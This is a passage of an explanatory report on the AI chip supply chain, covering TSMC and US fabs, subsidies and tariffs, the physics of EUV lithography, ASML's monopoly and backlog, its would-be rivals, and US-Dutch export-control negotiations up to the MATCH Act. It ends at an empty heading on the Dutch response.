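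Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Arizona-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300, in October 2025. The dies still need CoWoS packaging, and TSMC has no finished plant in the United States that can do it. AI dies made in Arizona therefore have to go back across the Pacific to become working chips. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) gives 2028 as the reported opening date for two TSMC packaging plants. The packaging company Amkor is building another in Arizona. Until these plants open, the first fab reduces US dependence on Taiwan for logic but hardly changes it for finished AI chips.

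TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on an earnings call in October 2026 that the company would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. One of the 13 may be the 3-nanometre fab described in *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (Evertiq, 2026), which should start production in the first half of 2028. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes former sugarcane fields in Chiayi becoming one of the world's largest packaging sites.

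TSMC can pay for both. Its revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with a gross margin of 66%. Wei also said that TSMC was considering building more plants in Texas and had discussed using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build.

### Intel, Samsung and Micron

Intel is the only American company that makes leading-edge logic chips. It began volume production with its newest process, 18A, in Arizona in late 2025, and uses it for its own laptop processors. Intel also has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. In theory, it could give the United States an alternative to TSMC for both making and packaging chips.

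Intel lacks large outside customers. Its manufacturing division had revenue of about $4.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, but only about $222 million came from outside the company. In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might pause or abandon its next manufacturing process, 14A, if it couldn't find a major customer. Chip designers are reluctant to commit because moving a chip to another foundry means redesigning much of it, and a delay could make them miss a whole product generation. Intel needs their orders to pay for the factories that would reassure them.

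Samsung is building a leading-edge plant in Taylor, Texas. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI chips there, but Nvidia's most advanced AI chips still come from TSMC.

Micron is building memory fabs in Idaho and New York and plans to package HBM in the United States. In December 2025 it expected the first wafers from its new Idaho fab in mid-2027. SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028, using memory chips from South Korea. HBM made entirely in America is therefore at least as far off as American CoWoS packaging, and memory is the larger part of a B300's cost.

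### Grants, a stake in Intel and tariffs

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, with $39 billion to support chip factories. By early 2025 the Commerce Department had agreed to grants of up to $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC, $6.2 billion for Micron and $4.7 billion for Samsung. TSMC's grant was about a tenth of the $65 billion it had promised to invest at the time, and is 2.5% of the amount it now plans to invest.

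The tax credit is now worth much more than the grants. In July 2025 Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of what a company spends on a qualifying plant, but kept the requirement that construction begin by the end of 2026. That deadline may help explain why TSMC started work on its fifth fab in December, with no date for production.

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government can buy another 5% if Intel stops owning a majority of its manufacturing business, which discourages Intel from selling it. The stake gave Intel cash and political support but no customers, though Nvidia invested $5 billion in the company soon afterwards. The stake also made the government a part-owner of one of TSMC's competitors while it was pressing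 TSMC to invest in America.

The US has so far exempted most AI equipment from tariffs. Horwich reports that exemptions covered about 69% of AI-related imports in 2025, which kept the effective rate on those imports to 4.5%, compared with 12.1% on other goods. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips but exempted those intended for American data centres. The duty mainly lets the US government collect its share when Nvidia's H200s pass through the United States on their way to China.

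The threat of wider chip tariffs gave Washington leverage in its trade deal with Taiwan, also announced in January. The agreement capped the general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and rewarded companies for building in America. While a Taiwanese company is building a US chip plant, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the special semiconductor duties. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

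Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of direct investment in return, and Taiwan's government agreed to support another $250 billion with credit guarantees. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the deal for TSMC's latest expansion, while TSMC attributes it to strong demand from American customers. Both probably mattered. The tariff terms make an American plant more valuable, but TSMC would be unlikely to build so many without orders to fill them.

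### Does moving production weaken Taiwan's protection?

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield", a phrase that the journalist Craig Addison popularised in a 2001 book. The idea is that an attack would cut off chips the whole world needs, so the United States has a strong reason to defend Taiwan and China has a reason not to attack it. If America could make its own chips, the argument goes, it would have less to lose by not defending Taiwan. In 2025, politicians from Taiwan's opposition Kuomintang made this argument against TSMC's expansion in Arizona.

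Supporters of the expansion reply that the American commitment to Taiwan is older than the island's chip industry. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for arms sales to the island, in 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded. They argue that Taiwan's position in the western Pacific would matter to Washington even without fabs, and that refusing to invest in the United States could have brought high tariffs and damaged relations with the country Taiwan most needs.

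The shield also affects each government differently. Beijing has less to lose than it once did because of American export controls, not because fabs moved to Arizona. The controls already stop Chinese companies from ordering their best AI chips from TSMC, though China still buys Taiwanese-made chips for phones, cars and computers.

The opposition's argument is weak for the next few years, because the United States will still need Taiwan for most advanced logic chips and nearly all CoWoS packaging. Taiwan's government has also tried to keep the newest technology at home. In late 2025 officials described a rule that overseas plants should stay two generations behind, and they rejected US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's proposal to split production for American demand equally between the two countries. The argument would become stronger in the 2030s if TSMC built all 12 of its planned American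 plants and brought them close to the newest process. Even then, the plants would need Japanese and Dutch tools, including ASML's EUV machines.

### Older kinds of chips

China is much stronger in older (legacy) chips. Its share of world production rose from about 17% in 2015 to 32% in 2023 and 40% in 2025, according to Rhodium Group, which expects China to have about half of world capacity for these chips by 2030. Legacy chips make up nearly 90% of semiconductor units sold. They control power and motors, read sensors and connect devices, but don't run AI models. One humanoid robot might need around 1,000 of them.

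The dependence matters because a shortage of inexpensive chips can halt production of a much more expensive product. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. Honda and other carmakers soon had to cut production or look urgently for substitutes, even though many of the chips cost only a few cents.

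Companies outside China can make most older chips, so they are less of a chokepoint than advanced packaging. But subsidised Chinese production could lower prices until competitors stop investing. The United States decided in December 2025 to put a new tariff on Chinese semiconductors but set the rate at zero until June 2027, which gives those competitors little protection for now.

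## Why does every advanced chip depend on ASML's machines?

Leading-edge chips contain patterns too fine for older lithography machines to print in one exposure. EUV machines can print them, and ASML was still the only company making EUV machines in October 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (2026). Chipmakers without EUV can get similar results by exposing a wafer repeatedly on older immersion DUV machines, but ASML also makes about nine-tenths of those. Several companies and the Chinese government are working on alternatives, but none has yet mass-produced leading-edge chips with one.

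### From a drop of tin to a printed wafer

An EUV machine makes its light from molten tin. A generator shoots 50,000 tiny droplets a second across a vacuum chamber, and a laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet into a disc. The second, much stronger pulse heats it to about 220,000 degrees Celsius and turns it into a plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

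Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine keeps its whole light path in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. An ordinary mirror would absorb it too, so EUV mirrors have many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and each boundary between layers reflects a little of the light. A good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that hits it. After ten reflections, less than 3% is left (0.7^10), which is why the machine needs such a powerful source.

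The mask is also a mirror. An absorbing material covers parts of it, and the light that reflects off the rest carries the pattern. More mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of the mask pattern's size and focus it on the wafer, where it changes the photoresist. The machine lights only a narrow strip at a time, so motors containing rare-earth magnets slide the mask and the wafer past the light in opposite directions. After the machine prints one rectangle of up to 26 by 33 millimetres, the wafer moves and the machine prints the next.

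An immersion DUV machine follows the same sequence, but its light is easier to work with. A laser produces it directly at 193 nanometres, and glass lenses can focus it. The machine keeps a thin film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which lets light reach the wafer at steeper angles than it could through air. Even the most advanced factories use DUV for most of a chip's layers and EUV only for the finest ones.

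### The resolution formula

The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure depends on three numbers:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light reaches the wafer. It equals the sine of the cone's half-angle multiplied by the refractive index of the material between the lens and the wafer. Water has an index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, so immersion machines reach an aperture of 1.35. In a vacuum the index is 1, so the aperture must stay below 1. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the resist, the mask design and how light strikes the mask. Its physical minimum is 0.25 for a single exposure of evenly spaced lines, and 0.3 is demanding but realistic in a factory.

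| Machine | Calculation with k1 = 0.3 | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.55 | 7 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than DUV light, but the smallest feature it can print is only three and a half times smaller, because immersion DUV machines have a numerical aperture four times as large.

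These numbers give the width of one line in a pattern of equally wide lines and gaps. In TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, the finest wires repeat about every 30 nanometres, so each line is about 15 nanometres wide. A standard EUV machine can print that in one exposure, while the narrowest lines an immersion machine can print in one exposure are much wider.

ASML's newest type of machine, High-NA EUV, uses larger mirrors to raise the aperture. The wider cone of light arriving at the mask would otherwise overlap with the light leaving it, so ASML shrinks the image by a factor of eight in one direction and four in the other. This halves the area of each exposure to about 430 square millimetres. Each processor die in an Nvidia B300 covers about 800 square millimetres. To print one with High-NA, a chipmaker would have to join two exposures almost perfectly, or Nvidia would have to design smaller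 dies.

In a July results interview, ASML (2026) said that Intel was using High-NA machines in production for its most advanced products. TSMC has been slower to adopt them, and said in 2025 that it could make its next generations of chips without them. A High-NA machine costs well over $300 million, and two exposures on a standard EUV machine may still be cheaper for some layers.

### Printing fine patterns without EUV

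A chipmaker can get below the 43-nanometre limit by printing one layer in several passes. In the simplest method, it prints every other line and etches those lines into the wafer. It then applies new resist and prints the remaining lines between them.

Another method uses the edges of the printed lines. The chipmaker deposits a thin film over the lines, etches it away everywhere except on their sides, and removes the original lines. Each line leaves two thin walls of film, so the new pattern has twice as many lines. Repeating the process gives four times as many and brings the limit down to about 11 nanometres, which is as fine as standard EUV. The walls form long, regular stripes, so the chipmaker needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit.

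In principle, immersion DUV can replace EUV, but it takes more work. In the mid-2010s ASML estimated that the critical layers of a 7-nanometre chip would need 34 lithography steps with immersion alone, compared with nine with EUV. ASML was trying to sell EUV machines at the time, but chipmakers' later choices support the general point that immersion takes more work. Every added exposure brings more etching, cleaning and measuring, and must line up with the pattern underneath. ASML's best immersion machines can align successive patterns to within 1.5 nanometres, but small errors still add up. If each of the 25 additional steps ruined 1% of the chips, together they would ruin 22%.

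TSMC showed that repeated patterning can be profitable when it launched its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 without EUV. But Intel also relied heavily on the method for its 10-nanometre process, which reached volume production about three years late.

China's SMIC can't buy EUV machines, but it has managed to make denser chips without them. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights reported that a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest process had denser circuits than SMIC's 7-nanometre chips, though considerably less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometre ones. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for comparable chips and had less than a third of TSMC's yield.

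Low yields hurt AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are larger. If flaws fall at random and average one per four square centimetres, about 78% of phone chips measuring one square centimetre would have no flaw, but only 14% of AI chips measuring eight square centimetres would. Designers can include spare circuits so that some flawed chips still work. Still, a country can much more easily make enough chips this way for its army or a flagship phone than for data centres.

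### How a technology from American laboratories became a Dutch monopoly

Much of the early research on EUV took place in the United States and Japan. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first images printed with EUV light. American national laboratories that had worked on nuclear weapons and fusion, and had unusual skill with X-ray optics and lasers, also took up EUV research.

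Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research in 1996. Intel expected to need the technology, so it formed a consortium called EUV-LLC with other American chipmakers. The consortium paid the Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories to continue the research.

Intel also needed a company to turn the research into a product. Nikon and Canon of Japan led the lithography market in the 1990s, but trade tensions with Japan kept them out of the consortium. The leading American lithography company, Silicon Valley Group, was already a member. According to Dylan, Intel wanted to add ASML so it would have more than one supplier.

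The electronics company Philips and ASM International, a maker of chip equipment, founded ASML in 1984, and Dutch government subsidies paid for about half of its research in its early years. In 1998 ASML started a European EUV project, Euclides, with the German optics company Zeiss. Euclides and EUV-LLC merged their efforts in 1999, and ASML received a licence to make machines based on the American work. In 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, which also had a licence, and so became the only lithography company with access to the American patents. The US government reviewed the purchase and allowed it after ASML agreed to sell a subsidiary that made precision optics.

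The patents gave ASML a head start but don't fully explain its monopoly. Nikon built experimental EUV machines in the 2000s and then gave up. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV didn't reach shops in large numbers until about 2019. For most of that time the light source was too weak to be useful. Development is estimated to have cost tens of billions of dollars in total, which few companies could have spent on a machine with so few possible buyers.

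ASML got its customers to share the risk. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of the company and contribute €1.4 billion to its research. Intel had hoped for competing suppliers but ended up funding only ASML. The next year ASML bought Cymer, the San Diego company that was struggling to make the light source work.

#### What is still American or German

Cymer still builds the light source in San Diego. Each source has more than 450,000 parts, and its laser comes from the German company Trumpf. Only Zeiss makes the mirrors, and ASML has owned about a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics business since 2016.

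ASML's site in Wilton, Connecticut, which once belonged to Silicon Valley Group, is its largest research base outside Europe. Engineers in San José, California, develop the electron-beam tools that find defects too small for ordinary inspection. But most of the supply chain is European. Dylan notes that ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mainly in the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union.

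This division of labour makes the machine hard to copy in any one country, including the United States. American factories can build the light source, but nobody in the country makes mirrors of the required quality or has experience assembling the whole machine. Much of that knowledge isn't written down. ASML stations engineers beside customers' machines, and they learn some maintenance tasks, such as replacing the wiring around the tin nozzle, only by doing them.

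### ASML's output and backlog

In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65 standard EUV machines and around 130 immersion DUV machines. It plans to add 30% to both in 2027 and is studying another 30% for 2028. These increases would bring EUV capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and about 110 in 2028.

Other published figures range from about 50 to 70 EUV machines a year, and most are consistent with ASML's own figures. ASML sold 48 in 2025. Dylan's figure of around 70 would fit 2026 if it includes the High-NA machines, which ASML counts separately.

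In July ASML had almost all the EUV orders it needed to fill 2027, and "a large number" for 2028. Some reports say that 2028 is nearly sold out, but ASML has not gone that far. The company no longer publishes its new orders every quarter, but it began 2026 with a backlog of about €39 billion, more than the €32.7 billion in sales it reported for all of 2025.

Demand has grown since then. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026) reports that ASML warned in October that its planned output would fall short of what customers wanted in both 2027 and 2028. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, adds that some customers have expressed interest in machines for 2029 and 2030, and that ASML is looking for ways to expand by more than 30% in 2028. Expressions of interest are not orders, though, and customers can lower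 their forecasts. ASML has to hire people and commit its suppliers to new parts long before it knows whether the AI boom will last.

Chipmakers can also get more output from the machines they already have. Servicing and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of ASML's sales. Many upgrades are software that speeds up a machine with little interruption. New models are faster too. MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives a rated speed of 260 wafers an hour for the coming NXE:3800F. ASML has also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source that should allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031. A brighter source delivers the fixed amount of light each wafer needs in less time.

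### How many machines does a gigawatt of AI chips need?

A rough calculation for a one-gigawatt data centre full of Nvidia B300s gives about one EUV machine working for a year.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.4 kW per B300, doubled to cover the rest of the site | 357,000 chips |
| Processor wafers | 19 finished B300s per wafer | 19,000 wafers |
| Memory wafers | 96 memory dies per B300, 350 usable dies per wafer, 5% lost in packaging | 103,000 wafers |
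| EUV exposures | 14 per processor wafer, 4 per memory wafer | 680,000 exposures |
| Output of one machine | 75 exposures an hour, averaged over the whole year | 660,000 exposures |

The most uncertain assumptions are the number of exposures per memory wafer and the machine's real speed. Memory makers differ widely in how many EUV exposures they use, and Micron made its memory for this generation of AI chips without any. The assumed speed of 75 exposures an hour is far below ASML's ratings because many machines are older models, all of them stop for maintenance, and chipmakers often use more light per wafer than the ratings assume.

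Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, implies a higher number. It projects about 700 EUV machines by 2031 and calculates that they could in theory make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 on. If the number of machines rises steadily from about 300, they will provide 3,000 machine-years in those six years, or three to four per gigawatt.

The estimates probably differ partly because the B300 calculation leaves out the central processors, network chips and ordinary memory in the same racks. Newer AI chips also use TSMC's 3-nanometre generation, which needs more EUV layers. A fair range is one to four machines per gigawatt.

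On that range, the 65 machines ASML can make in 2026 could support between 16 and 65 gigawatts of new AI chips each year, if chipmakers used them for nothing else. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the beginning of 2026. EUV machines are therefore probably not what limits AI chips today, which fits the evidence that memory is scarcer. But they could become the limit. Europe 2031 calculates that devoting half of all EUV capacity to AI would allow 390 to 430 gigawatts by 2031, only slightly more than the 373 gigawatts in its forecast. It expects growth to slow from 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of lithography.

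The calculation also shows how little chipmakers pay for EUV machines they can't do without. At $40,000 each, 357,000 B300s sell for about $14 billion. A standard EUV machine costs a little over $200 million and works for many years. As Dylan observes, ASML could charge much more without giving its customers a reason to buy fewer machines.

### Alternatives to ASML

#### xLight and Substrate

The American company xLight is developing a free-electron laser that would generate EUV light with a particle accelerator instead of tin. One accelerator could supply as many as 20 lithography machines from a separate building. In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in the company, whose executive chairman is Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger. xLight aimed to process its first wafers by 2028.

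If it works, the technology would make EUV faster and cheaper to run, but it wouldn't replace ASML. The light would still enter ASML's machines and reflect off Zeiss's mirrors. The technology would replace only Trumpf's laser and Cymer's source, which is already made in America.

Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, wants to replace the whole machine. It also uses a particle accelerator, but to produce X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV. It came out of secrecy in October 2025, having raised $100 million, and showed printed features of 12 nanometres, about what the resolution formula gives for standard EUV. It plans to make chips in its own factories from 2028.

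Printing a small feature is the easier part. A production machine must also align dozens of layers to within a nanometre or two, while processing more than a hundred wafers an hour with almost no defects. Substrate has published little evidence that its machine can do any of this. IBM and several Japanese companies spent years on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s before abandoning it. ASML took 18 years to get from prototype to product, so Substrate's three-year schedule looks very optimistic.

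#### Canon's nanoimprint

Canon already sells an alternative, a nanoimprint machine that presses a patterned stamp into liquid resist and so needs neither EUV light nor complicated mirrors. Canon launched the machine in 2023 and says it can print lines as narrow as 14 nanometres, enough for some layers of a 5-nanometre chip. It delivered one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium, in September 2024. In December 2025 Dai Nippon Printing announced a stamp with 10-nanometre lines, which it plans to mass-produce in 2027.

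Nanoimprint's main weakness is that the stamp touches the wafer, so particles can get caught between them and the tiny features on the stamp wear out. Dylan describes this as unsolved despite years of investment by Canon. Nanoimprint may suit memory chips better than processors, because memory has a regular pattern with spare cells that can take over from faulty ones.

Electron beams can draw finer lines than any of these methods, without a mask. But they draw the pattern bit by bit, which makes them far too slow for mass production.

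#### China's prototype

China has the strongest reason to build its own EUV machine, because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell one to China since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, and Huawei coordinated the work. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

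The light source is only one of the hard parts. According to Reuters, the project was struggling to match Zeiss's optics. A mirror with slightly uneven layers still reflects light but blurs the pattern. A working chip in 2028 or 2030 would still be only an early step towards factories that run dozens of reliable machines. But China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approach works, it can study parts from older machines, and it can afford to make expensive chips at a loss.

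Chinese companies are also still trying to master immersion DUV. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine made by Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. That project may matter sooner than the EUV prototype, because SMIC depends on imported immersion machines for all its advanced chips.

### American and Japanese toolmakers

The United States has three of the world's largest toolmakers. Applied Materials specialises in depositing films, Lam Research in etching, and KLA in inspection and measurement, where it has more than half of the market. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with the first two and leads in several kinds of tool. Lin's figures, from about 2021, show how the two countries divide the work:

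| Tool | American share | Japanese share |
|---|---|---|
| Physical vapour deposition (thin metal films) | 92% | Not given |
| Rapid thermal processing (brief, intense heating) | 90% | Not given |
| Etching of conducting layers | 84% | 16% |
| Etching of insulating layers | 36% | 60% |
| Wet etching and cleaning | 16% | 72% |
| Furnaces for diffusion and deposition | Not given | 84% |
| Electron-beam pattern writers | Not given | 91% |
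| Immersion DUV lithography | None | 9% (Nikon) |

American firms are strongest in deposition and in etching conducting layers. Lin considers rapid thermal processing an especially important chokepoint because factories use it at several stages. Mattson Technology, one of the three American suppliers in that category, has belonged to a Chinese state-backed investor since 2016, so its market share is a better guide to where the tools come from than to who profits from them.

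Deposition and etching tools also affect how well a country can manage without EUV. Repeated patterning replaces one difficult exposure with a series of deposition and etching steps, so SMIC needs more of the equipment that American companies lead in. Dutch officials complained for years that American tools were helping Chinese chipmakers make up for the lack of EUV machines, which ASML could not sell them. China's own toolmakers have made more progress with these tools than with lithography. AMEC has supplied etching tools for TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre production, though not for the finest features.

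Japan makes a smaller share of the world's lithography machines than it once did, but EUV could not work without other Japanese products. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all the blank plates for EUV masks, and a third, Lasertec, makes the machines that inspect those masks with EUV light. Japanese companies also make most of the resist that the light exposes.

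## Who has leverage over ASML?

Being ASML's home country has given the Netherlands little power over the United States. Washington has more power over ASML, because American law can apply to a Dutch machine through the American parts, software and chips in it. Between 2022 and 2024, the US government pressed the Dutch into restricting sales of immersion DUV machines to China. Congress is now close to passing the MATCH Act, which would push the Dutch further than they want to go.

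### The talks over immersion machines

By 2022 China could not buy ASML's EUV machines, but it could still buy the immersion DUV machines that SMIC used for its 7-nanometre chips. That October the US put export controls on 11 types of American chipmaking equipment. The controls hurt American toolmakers, Lam Research most of all, and would achieve less if Chinese factories could keep buying from Dutch and Japanese suppliers. The Biden administration therefore asked both countries to adopt similar controls.

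Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said in November 2022 that Washington could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached an agreement with the Dutch that has never been made public.

The rules that followed sorted machines by overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine lines up a new pattern with the one underneath. A lower figure is better. Overlay matters most to chipmakers without EUV, which have to print their finest layers in several passes. Dylan lists the models that each rule affected:

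| Date | Government | Action | ASML machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Licence requirement for overlay of 1.5 nm or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i |
| October 2023 | United States | Licence requirement for overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nm, if the buyer makes advanced chips | Older models, including NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| January 2024 | Netherlands | Withdrawal of export licences | NXT:2050i and 2100i |
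| September 2024 | Netherlands | Licence requirement for overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nm | Older models, including NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools | Machines re-exported from third countries |

The Dutch rule of June 2023 took effect only in September, and the government then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping its best immersion machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent Chinese customers 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and its share of immersion machine sales rose from 26% to 45%. ASML said it was mostly filling old Chinese orders, because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs.

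American officials thought the Dutch had promised something stricter. One of them told Dylan that the commitment was "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo complained to ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023. The number of shipments had surprised the Dutch government too, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink that month. Even after the Dutch withdrew the licences, ASML could still sell older models, and China bought 70% of ASML's immersion machines in 2024.

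### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

US export rules normally cover a foreign product on its way to China only if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, a limit called the de minimis threshold. If a €60 million lithography machine contained €3 million of controlled American parts, they would make up 5% of its value, so ASML could ship the machine without a US license.

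In October 2023 BIS lowered the threshold to 0% for the older immersion machines in the table, if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. A single controlled American part was now enough to bring the €60 million machine under American law.

The rule does not apply if the exporting country has put the same machine on its own control list, as the Dutch did in September 2024. ASML still needed licences, but it now had to apply for them in The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch government had regained its formal authority by adopting the restriction the Americans wanted.

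The foreign direct product rule also considers how a product was made, not just what is inside it. The versions BIS issued in December 2024 cover foreign chipmaking tools if their makers used certain American technology or software. They also cover tools that contain a chip from a factory with American equipment. Since nearly every advanced chip factory has American equipment, almost any modern lithography machine is covered, even if none of its parts come from the United States.

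BIS exempted direct exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, so the December 2024 rules mainly matter when a machine is already in another country. For example, a chipmaker in South-East Asia could need an American licence to sell a used ASML machine to a restricted Chinese factory.

ASML would find it very hard to defy an American order. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and the US government could stop ASML's subsidiary Cymer from shipping light sources out of San Diego.

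### Did the Americans fear Dutch retaliation?

Dylan, a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former US and Dutch officials about the talks. The study treats ASML as a favourable test because a middle power that can't get leverage from a company this hard to replace is unlikely to get much from a weaker chokepoint. Dylan sorted the officials' answers on whether the Netherlands would have restricted immersion machines on the same timetable without American pressure. Dylan also recorded which sources of Dutch leverage they mentioned and why they thought Washington had not used the foreign direct product rule sooner.

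The interviews supported the view that the Dutch acted because of American pressure. Some evidence suggests that the Dutch also influenced the Americans. In October 2022 Alan Estevez, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, described the controls on American toolmakers as a "down payment" that showed allies the US was willing to bear some of the cost. Officials also credited the Dutch with a small but expert negotiating team, close cooperation with ASML and Rutte's personal attention. Even the American claim of jurisdiction in October 2023 helped the Dutch, who could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them.

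Dylan finds less leverage in these events than first appears. The October 2022 controls were only partly a concession, because the US would not have imposed them unless it expected them to set back Chinese chip production. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the long gap between the January 2023 agreement and the Dutch rules was not the result of successful stalling. When ASML's shipments went beyond what the US expected, the Dutch withdrew the licences.

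One former US official called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. The main reason the officials gave for holding back was Biden's commitment to working with allies. Some also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products without American parts. No official mentioned a risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delay.

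Dylan's three conditions for leverage help explain why. ASML meets the first, since the US has no substitute for its machines. The second is that the US would lose more than the Netherlands from a cut-off, which is less clear. Stopping EUV exports would badly damage American chip designers, but it would also wreck the largest company in the Netherlands. The Dutch would have to block machines for Taiwan and South Korea too, because most of America's AI chips and memory come from there.

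The Netherlands clearly fails the third condition, the ability to withstand escalation. Washington could respond to Dutch retaliation by blocking parts for ASML, and could extend the dispute to banking or defence. One interviewee found such retaliation "hard to imagine" for this reason.

The study has important limits. It previews an unpublished paper, and Dylan spent only a few weeks on the research. The post does not give the number of interviews, which was probably small. Many of the Americans now think they should have pushed harder, which may affect how they remember their earlier caution. Former officials may also prefer to explain their restraint as loyalty to allies rather than fear of them. If the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines, the Americans had little reason to discuss the possibility.

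Still, events support the finding. When the United States claimed authority over Dutch machines in 2023, the Netherlands did not retaliate, and it adopted the same controls within a year. The interviews are a weaker guide to what happens under an administration that cares less about its allies, because the Biden administration held back mainly out of concern for the alliance.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would restrict sales of all immersion DUV machines to China, including the older ones ASML can still sell there. It would also restrict repairs and technical support for machines Chinese factories already own. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026), allies would have 150 days to agree on matching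 controls. If they did not, Washington could impose its own on any equipment with American technology, software or components.

Japan faces the same deadline. The bill could affect Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon as well as ASML.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators softened the original plan to ban servicing outright, so that ASML would instead need American permission to service restricted machines in China. This would be easier on ASML if Washington granted permission freely. But it would also give the US government continuing power over ASML's Chinese business, because it could tighten or relax the permission rules during trade talks with Beijing.

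#### Its progress through Congress

In July lawmakers moved to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Supporters needed the approval of Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, and got it on December 3. Scott then led a hearing at which senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip smuggling. The controversy over Nvidia increased support for all three bills.

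A few days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might have to wait until the new year. However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), its final version of the defence bill, dated December 8, included all three measures. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

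The president would still have to sign the bill, and his administration would have to carry it out. On December 9 ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, Sebastian Reyn, told Dutch members of parliament that this was not certain, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026). He has some reason for doubt, because the Trump administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and has suspended other export controls as part of its truce with Beijing.

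#### The Dutch response

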